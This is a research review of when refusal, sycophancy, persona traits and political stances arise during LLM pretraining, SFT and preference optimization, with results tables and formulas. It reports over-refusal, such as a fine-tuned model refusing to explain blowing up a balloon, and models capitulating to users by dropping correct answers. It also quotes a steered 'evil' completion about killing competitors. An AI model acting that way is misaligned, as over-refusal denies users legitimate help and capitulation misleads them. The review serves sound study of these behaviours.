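Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that base models refuse some harmful requests, which challenges the common assumption that refusal develops only in fine-tuning. They gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The corresponding chat models refused 90% and 3%.

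An obvious explanation is that the base models learned to refuse from an assistant's answers in their training data. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted its answers, including its refusals, all over the web. A later model trained on these pages could learn that an assistant declines harmful requests, even if its developer never trained it to refuse.

ChatGPT transcripts in the training data can't be the only reason that base models refuse harmful requests. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests it was given, even though the web text in its training data predates ChatGPT's release. Pythia 12B, whose public training text contains no known ChatGPT transcripts, refused 13% with a plain prompt, according to a follow-up test in the post's comments.

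They may still explain the way newer base models refuse. Many refusals from Qwen and Gemma resembled those of a chat model, while LLaMA 1's were short and blunt. When steered along its own refusal direction, LLaMA 1 often said that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help, which Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal". A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* suggested that people online very often write that they can't help because they don't know how. A base model could pick up that reply without learning anything about safety.

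This doesn't explain why the models refused harmful requests so much more often than harmless ones. Perhaps they had learned from fiction and ordinary conversation that an assistant is likely to turn down a request to commit a crime. One commenter observed that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". If so, the base model is predicting a character's reply, and its refusal rate should depend heavily on how the prompt describes that character. Pythia's refusal rate did depend heavily on this description. When the prompt introduced the assistant as helpful and polite, Pythia refused every harmful request, though many of the refusals were incompetent.

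Developers' choices about pretraining data, as well as leaked transcripts, may have influenced Qwen and Gemma. Commenters noted that Qwen2's developers had added instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models to pretraining, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data for safety.

However, adding instructions to pretraining doesn't necessarily create a strong precursor of refusal. Olmo 3's precursor was weak even though its mid-training included instructions. The content of the data probably matters more, especially whether it contains refusals. Developers can also add refusals deliberately, as *Safety Pretraining* (2025) did by turning harmful web pages into refusal dialogues. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that base models pretrained with safety reflections produced fewer harmful completions.

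Kissane and colleagues also found signs that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism in some models. When they steered the base models toward refusal, the models refused over 88% of harmful requests. Steering directions from the chat models worked as well as the base models' own. Further tests suggested that Qwen and Gemma already used this direction when refusing. The evidence for LLaMA 1 was much weaker, and they suspect that fine-tuning changed its mechanism more.

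Refusal is most likely partly present in some base models and nearly absent in others, so a single date for all models would be misleading. The steering result appears to conflict with Reblitz-Richardson's claim that post-training builds refusal anew, but the two findings rest on different measurements. Steering tests whether a base model can turn a direction into a refusal, while cosine similarity measures how closely the base model's own direction matches the one found after post-training. The models also differ in their pretraining data.

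The 48% figure also warrants some caution. It is an average over only three models, the scoring depends on a list of opening phrases, and small changes to a prompt can change a base model's answers considerably. The paper advises against relying on the exact rates.

### How quickly fine-tuning teaches refusal

A model needs few examples to learn to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on data with about 5% refusals was often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

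In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. Llama 3.1 8B then complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, but it properly answered only about 40% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. For example, it refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

Kim and Kim traced much of this problem to the stock apology at the start of most refusals. When they removed the apology from the data but kept the explanation of why the request was harmful, the model still complied with only 2% of AdvBench requests, and it answered 71% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 39%. When every explanation named the specific thing the user had asked for, the model answered 80% of the harmless requests and complied with 4% of AdvBench requests. Larger sets of safety examples gave the same pattern.

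The harmful requests were the same in each version, so a shortage of examples can't explain the false refusals. The base model probably had enough information to avoid them, but the stock apology made it more likely to react to alarming words. This fits the evidence that models recognize harmful requests before they learn to refuse them. SFT has to connect refusal to that recognition, but it can easily connect refusal to a cruder signal, such as alarming words.

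Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tracked refusal during SFT by training five models on Arabic data containing only refusals. Refusal of harmful prompts reached its ceiling within a few steps. Refusal of harmless prompts passed 80% by step 10 in three models and by step 30 in the other two. The experiment shows how quickly training can make a model refuse almost everything, but it can't show when refusal first appears, because all five models had already been instruction-tuned and refused 70–86% of harmful prompts at the start.

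Mixing in helpful examples made the models more selective about what they refused, but this could take longer. Trained on 70% helpful examples and 30% refusals, the ALLaM model refused 39.9% of harmless prompts at step 50 and 19.5% at step 200. It refused more than 92% of harmful prompts throughout, so tracking only harmful prompts would have shown almost no change between these two checkpoints.

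DPO after SFT had no consistent effect on refusal. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it lowered refusal of harmless prompts from 18.6% to 13.7% and of harmful prompts from 92.4% to 89.5%. In Llama 3 8B, it raised refusal of harmless prompts from 22.0% to 31.3% and of harmful prompts from 92.8% to 96.2%. Zbib and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both rates for each model after every stage.

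## When does sycophancy appear, and why do studies name different stages?

Reliable refusal usually appears during SFT, but researchers have attributed sycophancy to pretraining, SFT and preference optimization, sometimes for the same model. One reason is that the word covers at least two behaviors: deference, in which a model's answer moves toward a view the user has stated, and capitulation, in which the model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects. Deference is already present in base models. Capitulation to a plain objection seems to come mostly from post-training, although the evidence on base models is mixed. The stage that strengthens capitulation differs between training recipes.

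### The usual explanation and its early critics

The common view is that models learn sycophancy because people like to be agreed with. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and training rewards the model for writing the kind they prefer. Yao and colleagues, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, recount how this view became common. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five leading assistants. They also found that, in Anthropic's preference data, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people chose.

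Earlier studies had already found contrary evidence. Perez and colleagues (2022) reported that large pretrained models agreed with a user's stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM, and instruction tuning made it stronger. But when the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) reran one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's base models, the models were at most very slightly sycophantic. These studies used different models and different tests, so it was hard to tell which difference mattered.

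### Three benchmarks after every stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the common view by running three benchmarks on three open models after each training stage:

- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions and then argues for a wrong answer. The score is the share of rebuttals that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.
- The Perez tests, from the 2022 study, give a short biography in which the user states an opinion, and then ask the model about the same issue. A model that ignored the user would side with them about 50% of the time.
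- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice and measures whether the response validates the user, avoids direct guidance, or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
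| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's. Preference optimization raised the score in only four of them, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference optimization plays a secondary role, and that developers should look for the cause of sycophancy in their pretraining and SFT data.

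The 92% figure somewhat overstates SFT's contribution because it compares total scores, which include whatever the base model already had and, on the Perez tests, the 50% that a neutral model would get. Tülu 3's score on those tests rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the DPO checkpoint. SFT contributed 12.7 points and DPO 7.2, which is over a third of the increase. In Olmo 3, the largest increase on the same tests came later still, with 11.7 points during RLVR.

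The ELEPHANT average also leaves out changes in two measures on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On those posts, DPO made both models avoid direct guidance more often, by 18 points for Olmo 3 and 16 points for Tülu 3. But it also made Olmo 3 accept the poster's framing 17 points less often. For that model at least, DPO seems to have changed the kind of social sycophancy more than the total.

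Three of the four increases were in Olmo 3, one on each benchmark. The best evidence that preference optimization can cause sycophancy also comes from Olmo 3.

### How preference data can teach capitulation

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked each model 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. They then challenged the answer in 11 ways that didn't suggest another answer, such as "Are you sure?", and in 6 ways that did. The table shows how often the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

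| Model and stage | Challenge names no alternative | Challenge names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B final | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B final | 5.3% | 65.7% |

When challenges included no alternative answer, Olmo 3's rate of giving in more than doubled at DPO. When they did include one, the model already gave in almost every time after SFT, so DPO could barely raise the rate. Researchers who ran only one set of challenges would therefore attribute the behavior to DPO or SFT depending on which set they ran.

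This explains much of the apparent conflict with Yang and colleagues. Both studies found that capitulation rose at DPO in Olmo 3 and fell in Tülu 3, and they disagree mainly about the size of the Olmo 3 rise. SycEval's rebuttals always propose a specific wrong answer, and Blank and colleagues also found no increase in that condition.

DPO probably had opposite effects in the two models because their developers made the preference pairs differently. For nearly half of Olmo 3's pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. Ai2 relied on the gap in quality between these two models, but they also differ in sycophancy. The larger model gave in to 13.6% of the challenges that offered no alternative, and the smaller one to 0.6%.

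DPO works as if it gave each response $y$ a reward,

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability of the response under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the model before DPO, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training raises the reward of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. If one teacher $C$ writes all the preferred responses and another teacher $R$ all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the data is

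$$\ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}.$$

The student therefore learns to favor whatever $C$ is more likely to write than $R$, including habits unrelated to the developer's reason for preferring $C$. For sycophancy, Blank and colleagues approximated this quantity by $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the two teachers give in. For Olmo 3's original teachers, the ratio is about 22.5 and its logarithm is about 3.1.

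They then trained Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint on responses from 15 different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in how often the students gave in. A student of the original pair gave in to 38.1% of the challenges. When the team swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. (The swap also damaged the model, whose accuracy on the MMLU exam dropped from 56% to 39%.)

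The difference in sycophancy between the two teachers matters more than how sycophantic the preferred teacher is. Llama 3.1 8B gave in to 44.9% of challenges, more than three times the rate of Qwen3 32B. But the teacher paired with it, Llama 3.2 1B, also gave in fairly often (24.2%), and their student ended up at only 22.2%. Teacher size doesn't explain the pattern either. OLMo 2 7B is more sycophantic than OLMo 2 32B, and the student became more sycophantic when the 7B model wrote the preferred responses. The log-ratio doesn't fully explain the results, though. Llama 3.2 3B and 1B differ by only two points, so the log-ratio predicts almost no change, but their student rose from 12.5% before DPO to 21.9%.

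Tülu 3's developers collected responses from a varied pool of models and used GPT-4-class judging to pick the better ones, so the chosen and rejected responses are less likely to differ consistently in sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced these responses with ones from the two Qwen teachers, Tülu 3's sycophancy rate after DPO was 27.0% instead of 7.0%.

The team could not trace the effect to particular examples. Only 11 of Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs contain a user correcting a fact, and none of these shows sycophantic agreement. A language model that judged every pair classified 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user. The team also ranked the pairs with an attribution method that had removed 63% of another unwanted behavior in earlier work, but deleting up to 60,000 of the top-ranked pairs had little effect on sycophancy. Training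 on 75,000 random pairs from the two-teacher data produced about the same rate of sycophancy as the full DPO stage. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that methods that changed only the data or the loss failed to control this sycophancy.

Ordinary SFT on the preferred responses raised the rate only to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's, while six other objectives that learn from contrasts matched or exceeded DPO. These results weaken a second argument by Yang and colleagues, that the model's exposure to sycophancy was greatest during SFT. They scored training examples by how strongly each activated a sycophancy direction, and found similar averages for SFT and preference data, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples. Those averages don't measure the difference between preferred and rejected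 responses, which is what DPO learns from. By the same scores, preferred responses were more sycophantic than rejected ones in all three model families.

The original explanation still fails, since nobody expressed a preference in the two-teacher data. The label depended only on which model wrote the response. Human preferences may have an indirect influence, though, because many SFT examples come from commercial models that have been through preference training, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

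### A firm model can look resistant

Every rate so far depends on how sure the model was before anybody challenged it. Yao and colleagues separate a model's firmness from the force of a suggestion. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once on its own and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probabilities of the answer letters. If $\hat a$ is the model's own answer and $x$ is the answer that the suggestion $s$ names, then

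$$\text{gap}_0 = \ln \frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)}, \qquad \text{gap}(s) = \ln \frac{p(\hat a \mid s)}{p(x \mid s)}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}(s).$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability without the suggestion. The first gap measures firmness, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that gap. The model flips if $x$ becomes its answer, which can happen only if the push is at least as large as the first gap.

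Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and a particular wrong answer 20%. The gap between their log-probabilities is $\ln 3$, or 1.1. If a user suggests the wrong answer and this push lowers the gap by 1.5, the gap becomes −0.4 and the model switches to the wrong answer. Now suppose the post-trained version gives the same answers 97% and 1%, a gap of 4.6. Even if the push is twice as strong, at 3.0, the gap is still 1.6, so the correct answer remains almost five times as probable as the wrong one. The table extends this hypothetical example to four questions.

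| Question | Base model: gap before and after a push of 1.5 | Post-trained model: gap before and after a push of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 → −1.0 (flips) | 2.0 → −1.0 (flips) |
| 2 | 1.1 → −0.4 (flips) | 4.6 → 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.0 → 0.5 | 7.0 → 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 → 2.0 | 9.0 → 6.0 |

After post-training, the user's opinion moves the model twice as far, but the model changes its answer half as often. A benchmark that counts only changed answers would therefore make post-training appear to reduce sycophancy.

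Real models behave much like this. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of 7–8 billion parameters. Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's answer over its runner-up by between 2 and 20, while accuracy on MMLU changed by only a few points. When they sorted questions by the size of this lead, the push from "I think the answer is X" varied by at most a factor of two or three within a checkpoint, but flips became much rarer as the lead grew. A low flip rate in this setting therefore mostly reflects large leads. Large leads also make wrong answers harder to correct, so they aren't obviously desirable.

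### Deference comes first

Every base model in the study deferred to claims in the prompt, as measured by push. The sources of a claim also ranked in nearly the same order of influence for base models as for their post-trained descendants. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons, such as whether a professor moves the model more than a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The difference had the same direction in the base model and its descendant in 196 of 200 cases across lineages and datasets.

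The effect in base models is smaller than this may suggest, because naming an option raises its probability even if nobody endorses it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim that the answer is B. Beyond the effect of naming the option, a professor's or user's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds in base models, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Post-training raised this to between two and four units in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and left it about the same in models built on Llama 3.1. So deference begins in pretraining, but some post-training recipes strengthen it a lot.

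Next-token prediction plausibly teaches this, because in most text a statement that the answer is B is decent evidence that the next answer will be B, and stronger evidence if a professor makes it. Huang and Cai cite *Learning to be fooled* (2026), in which the response to a suggested answer switched on within a few billion tokens of OLMo 2's pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found, early in pretraining, a direction that steers models toward sycophancy.

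Yao and colleagues found a different pattern for capitulation, which they tested by letting the model answer and then replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They could measure it in three base models, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. These gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at every level of firmness, except for Qwen2.5 on the questions where it was least sure, and almost none of their firmest ones. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. At equal firmness, every post-trained checkpoint gave in more often than its base model.

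Sycophancy had already increased after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave in most often and DPO lowered the rate, as Blank and colleagues also found. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at every stage.

A reply that named another answer had a much larger effect. Post-trained models switched to the user's answer on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. They often switched even when their original answer was firm. After each post-training stage, OLMo 2 replaced all of its firmest answers with the user's. Qwen2.5 Instruct replaced only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so post-training doesn't have to produce this pattern.

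Base models differed when the objection offered an alternative answer. Mistral's base model kept its firm answers, but Llama 3.1's switched on about half the questions, regardless of how firm its original answers were. The finding that capitulation is largely absent before post-training therefore applies only to objections that offer no alternative.

### Three different starting points

Huang and Cai followed both behaviors through all 741 of their checkpoints, most of them from pretraining. To make early and late checkpoints comparable, they wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves. Each moral story appears once with the assistant calling the action wrong and once with the assistant calling it acceptable. The user then states the opposite opinion, challenges the verdict without naming another, or makes a neutral remark ("I have been looking at this particular question again this evening").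 Capitulation is the extra flipping that pressure causes:

$$S = \text{flip rate under pressure} - \text{flip rate after the neutral remark}$$

The subtraction matters because early checkpoints don't keep to a verdict reliably. At the end of its main pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B dropped the verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone. Without the control, a study would count all of those cases as sycophancy.

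In most lineages both behaviors were present before post-training, but they appeared at different points. K2-Horizon 3.7B, another open model with public checkpoints, already deferred and capitulated at the first checkpoint Huang and Cai measured, and it showed no sustained trend over the next 52. Both behaviors may therefore have started before that first checkpoint.

In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation to an opposing opinion jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when Ai2 introduced data containing instructions. Capitulation to bare challenges rose from −0.03 to 0.17 about 2,000 steps later. The model responded the same way as before to an opinion stated before any verdict, so it had not become more deferential in general. The flip rate after an opposing opinion rose from about 0.70 to 0.91, while the rate after the neutral remark fell from 0.46 to about 0.32. That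 fall reflects greater stability and accounts for roughly two fifths of the increase in $S$ for opposing opinions.

In Apertus 8B, capitulation rose from 0.10 in the base model to 0.27 after SFT. It is less clear when the behavior began than in Olmo 3, because some earlier pretraining checkpoints had reached 0.26. Apertus's pretraining data also included instruction-style text, but capitulation mostly stayed low during pretraining, so such text doesn't always produce the behavior as quickly as it seemed to in Olmo 3.

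Post-training then raised capitulation in some lineages and lowered it in others. Across 29 lineages, the median size of the change from the base model to the released one was 0.11. The direction can also depend on the subject. Post-training for Olmo 3 7B Instruct lowered capitulation on moral stories but raised it from 0.39 to 0.50 on factual claims.

### Which questions a model yields on

Two models can yield equally often on average and do so on different questions. Huang and Cai capture this with an item map, which records how much an opposing opinion affects the model on each of 240 questions. For question $i$, the entry is the average over both planted verdicts (and over different wordings and answer orders) of

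$$\operatorname{logit}\,\text{flip}_i(\text{opposing opinion}) - \operatorname{logit}\,\text{flip}_i(\text{neutral remark}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Hermes 3 and Meta's Instruct model both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base, but they reacted differently to an opposing opinion in a story where the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The opinion raised the chance of a flip from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model, which are shifts of about 4.7 and 0.4 on the logit scale.

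To find out when a released model's map forms, Huang and Cai tried to predict it from earlier checkpoints. Some questions are easy to dislodge even without pressure, so they first made a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then added that checkpoint's item map and measured how much of the remaining error it removed:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{prediction error with the map}}{\text{prediction error without the map}}$$

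They calculated the errors on questions they had not used to fit the prediction. A value of 0.9 means the earlier map removed 90% of the remaining error, and 0 means it didn't help.

Across the 29 lineages, the base model's map had a median value of only 0.03. In Olmo 3 7B, the value after SFT was 0.53 for the Instruct model and 0.89 for the reasoning model, and after DPO it was more than 0.9 for both. The maps were also unstable during pretraining in the OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3 lineages, where even neighboring checkpoints typically predicted little of each other's maps.

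The map can change greatly while the average stays the same, so a developer who tracked only the average would wrongly conclude that post-training had no effect. On factual claims in the chat template, an opposing opinion raised the flip rate by 0.25 in both the Olmo 3 32B base model and the finished reasoning model. For the full set of pressure sentences, however, the base model's map had a value of 0.12 for predicting the finished model's map, compared with 0.93 for the DPO checkpoint's map and 0.20 for that of the Instruct model, which shares the same base.

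The DPO checkpoint's success in predicting the final model is partly expected, since only RLVR separates them and RLVR usually changed the map little. The low values for base models are more informative, but they don't mean that pretraining is irrelevant. In the three post-training routes that Huang and Cai broke down this way, a pretraining checkpoint's answers without pressure could explain 30–45% of the final map on their own. For several models, the base model's internal activations also improved the prediction slightly. Post-training forms the part of the pattern specific to pressure.

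SFT and preference optimization seem to cause most of this change. Ai2 also trained five versions of Olmo 3 7B without either stage, applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. For those versions, the base model's map had values between 0.33 and 0.94, which means that much more of the original pattern remained.

This means an auditor's results from one model may not carry over to another with the same base. Results from Tülu 3 70B's DPO checkpoint correctly identified 90% of the questions on which the final model was most sensitive to pressure. Results from a different model with the same base identified 50%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

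### Do base models capitulate?

The studies still give very different answers for base models.

| Study | What the user does | First answer | Result for base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | objects, with no alternative | the model's own, correct | mostly 20% or less |
| Yao and colleagues | names another answer | the model's own, correct | about half in Llama 3.1; near zero for firm answers in Mistral |
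| Yang and colleagues (SycEval) | names another answer | the model's own, correct | 59–78% |
| Huang and Cai | states the opposite opinion | written by the researchers | 54 points above the neutral remark in Olmo 3 7B |

Differing definitions explain a good part of the spread in reported rates. Rates are higher when the user's reply supplies an alternative answer than when it only objects. Such a reply also invites deference, because it puts a new claim in the prompt. Huang and Cai's measures can separate deference from abandoning an earlier answer. In the Olmo 3 7B base model, 0.42 of the 0.54 is deference, meaning movement toward whichever side the user takes regardless of the planted verdict. SycEval mixes the two even more, since half of its rebuttals come before the question, when the model has no answer to abandon.

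SycEval also has no neutral control. A base model that solves a mathematics problem correctly may well get it wrong on a second attempt even if no user disagrees, so some of the 59–78% is probably ordinary unreliability rather than sycophancy.

Different prompt formats make the base models' scores even harder to compare. Yang and colleagues gave chat models an ordinary conversation, but gave base models the exchange as plain text, with the label "Revised Answer:" before the second answer. To a model that predicts text, this label is a strong hint that the answer has changed. The drop in SycEval scores from base models to SFT models may therefore come partly from the prompt.

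The Perez tests have a similar problem. The prompt describes one person's opinions, asks a question about them and ends with "Answer:". A base model that picks the option that matches those opinions may be predicting how that person would answer, not how an assistant would.

Changing the format also changed the amount of capitulation in Huang and Cai's study. On factual claims, the Olmo 3 7B base model's capitulation was 0.39 with plain speaker labels and 0.26 in a chat template. The template had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1 8B, raising capitulation from 0.06 to 0.13. These shifts matter, but they are too small to explain the gap between 20% and 78%.

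Filtering matters most for social sycophancy. Base models often rambled when asked for advice, and Yang and colleagues kept only 15–48% of the base models' ELEPHANT answers, compared with more than 90% for most later checkpoints. The filter raised the Olmo 3 base model's average from about 37% to 53%, which cut the apparent jump at SFT from 47 points to 31. The filtered comparison is still imperfect because the posts that draw coherent advice from a base model may not be typical. Filtering for coherence would not have helped where the models had to give a one-word verdict on the poster. The Olmo 3 base model cleared the poster 99.7% of the time and the SmolLM3 base model 0.2%, apparently because each was biased toward one label regardless of the post.

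Yao and colleagues excluded the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. Their conclusion about base models and bare objections therefore rests on three models.

These explanations don't resolve every conflict. Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues (2026) in which base models of 3–4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers after a bare challenge, but they also cite Gupta and colleagues (2026), who concluded that base models "barely cave". The results for Llama 3.1 8B are also hard to reconcile. Its base model switched about half of its answers when Yao and colleagues named an alternative, but on Huang and Cai's factual claims, an opposing opinion raised the flip rate by only 6 to 13 points. Yao and colleagues used the model's own answers to four-option questions and counted every switch, while Huang and Cai planted verdicts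 on true-or-false claims and subtracted the effect of a neutral remark. Running both procedures on the same questions would show which of these differences matters.

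## When do character traits and stated values take shape?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four character traits (sycophancy, evil, impoliteness and humor) through the training of Olmo 3 7B. For most of these traits, they could steer the model after only 0.22% of pretraining. Stated values, such as a model's position on immigration, seem to change most during SFT. These findings are compatible because steering tests which characters a model can portray, while stated values are what it says when nobody asks it to play a character.

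### Four traits in Olmo 3 7B

For each trait, the team extracted a direction called a persona vector by taking the model's average activations while it portrayed the trait and subtracting its average activations while it portrayed the opposite. For evil, one description was of a man named Alex who wants others to suffer, and the other was of an Alex devoted to human wellbeing. The model was given five versions of each description and, for each version, continued 20 situations, such as Alex finding a neighbor's lost wallet. The team kept only continuations that scored above 50 out of 100 for both coherence and portrayal of the intended character.

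They tested each vector on 20 new situations that came with no description of Alex's character. The steering effect is the change in the trait score:

$$\Delta = \text{score with the vector added} - \text{score without it}$$

In Olmo 3's base checkpoints, the push was 0.5 times the typical activation size for three of the traits and 0.3 times for humor.

The team sampled 17 checkpoints between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens. The first two gave no usable vectors, but the third, at about 13 billion tokens, did. At 21 billion tokens, the model completed "If Alex had to deal with competitors in business" with a bland remark about producing things, but with the evil vector added, it wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them".

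The traits did not all appear at the same time. The evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, close to the first checkpoint where extraction worked, so the study can't show how the effect grew. Humor was barely steerable even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that traits appear earlier if they are common online and simple to express. This is plausible, but they did not count how often each trait occurs in the training data.

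Two controls make it unlikely that any large push would have had the same effect. Random directions, and vectors built from the same text with the trait labels shuffled, had effects near zero, while the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times larger.

The early vectors were still quite different from the later ones. At the earliest usable checkpoint, a vector's cosine similarity with its counterpart from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, though that is far above chance in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Even so, vectors from early checkpoints could steer the released Instruct model, and later ones generally steered it more strongly.

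A cosine of 0.3 is less surprising because the vector depends heavily on the prompts. The team also extracted evil vectors from dialogues and from short stories. At the same checkpoint, vectors from the three kinds of text had cosines below 0.5 with one another, yet each could steer the model on the other kinds. The model therefore probably has a family of related evil directions, rather than a single one that pretraining gradually uncovers.

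### What the Apertus replication can confirm

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on Apertus 8B and found usable vectors at its earliest public checkpoint, 210 billion tokens (1.4%) into training. That is about 16 times as much text as Olmo 3 had processed at its onset, so the Apertus result can't distinguish a trait that became steerable at 13 billion tokens from one that became steerable at 200 billion. The replication supports an early onset in a second model family, but the evidence for the 13-billion-token date comes only from Olmo 3.

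The Apertus results also weaken the claim that early vectors still work after post-training. Most of them steered the Instruct model, but evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on it.

### How SFT changes a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied models' values by measuring the positions they take on contested topics. They collected 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The average probability of stance $s$ over all answers on topic $T$ is $v(T)_s$, the model's expected share of answers taking that stance.

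They then defined two measures for a training phase that runs from checkpoint $t$ to checkpoint $t'$:

$$\text{drift magnitude} = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

$$\text{drift time} = \frac{\text{steps until the share is within the 95\% confidence interval of its peak or low point}}{\text{total steps in the phase}}$$

Suppose SFT lasts 1,000 steps and the share of supportive answers rises from 0.30 to a peak of 0.55, where it stays. If the share first enters the confidence interval of 0.55 at step 90, the drift magnitude is 0.25 and the drift time is 0.09. Drift time means little when the magnitude is small, because the share may be within the confidence interval almost from the start.

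The team fine-tuned four base models, Llama 3 at 3B and 8B and Qwen3 at 4B and 8B, on two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's share of neutral answers by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The team saved a checkpoint every 500 steps in a run of about 6,000, so this drift time means the change was nearly complete by the first checkpoint and may have happened sooner. Alpaca barely changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 0.15.

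These changes resemble the stances in the training data. Among examples related to the test questions, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. But in a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals to take a position, so the model may have learned to avoid such questions more than it learned a moderate view.

Evidence from much larger models is similar, although it concerns safety behavior rather than political stances. In an informal 2026 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of alignment dilemmas, refusal and cheating on programming tasks, these models behaved very similarly to the production versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The team attributes this behavior to the combination of pretraining and SFT, and does not extend the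 finding to other model families.

### Stances before SFT

Bhatia and colleagues measured changes from the base model onward, so they can't say how much pretraining contributes. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) tested the Olmo 3 7B base model and its post-trained versions. The study used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare, and collected 2,160 answers to each by varying the wording and sampling repeatedly.

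The base model already leaned the same way as the SFT and DPO versions on eight policy issues, for example toward more environmental protection. Its stances were weaker, and on two issues they were not statistically significant. Base models follow instructions poorly, which could make their stances look weaker than they are.

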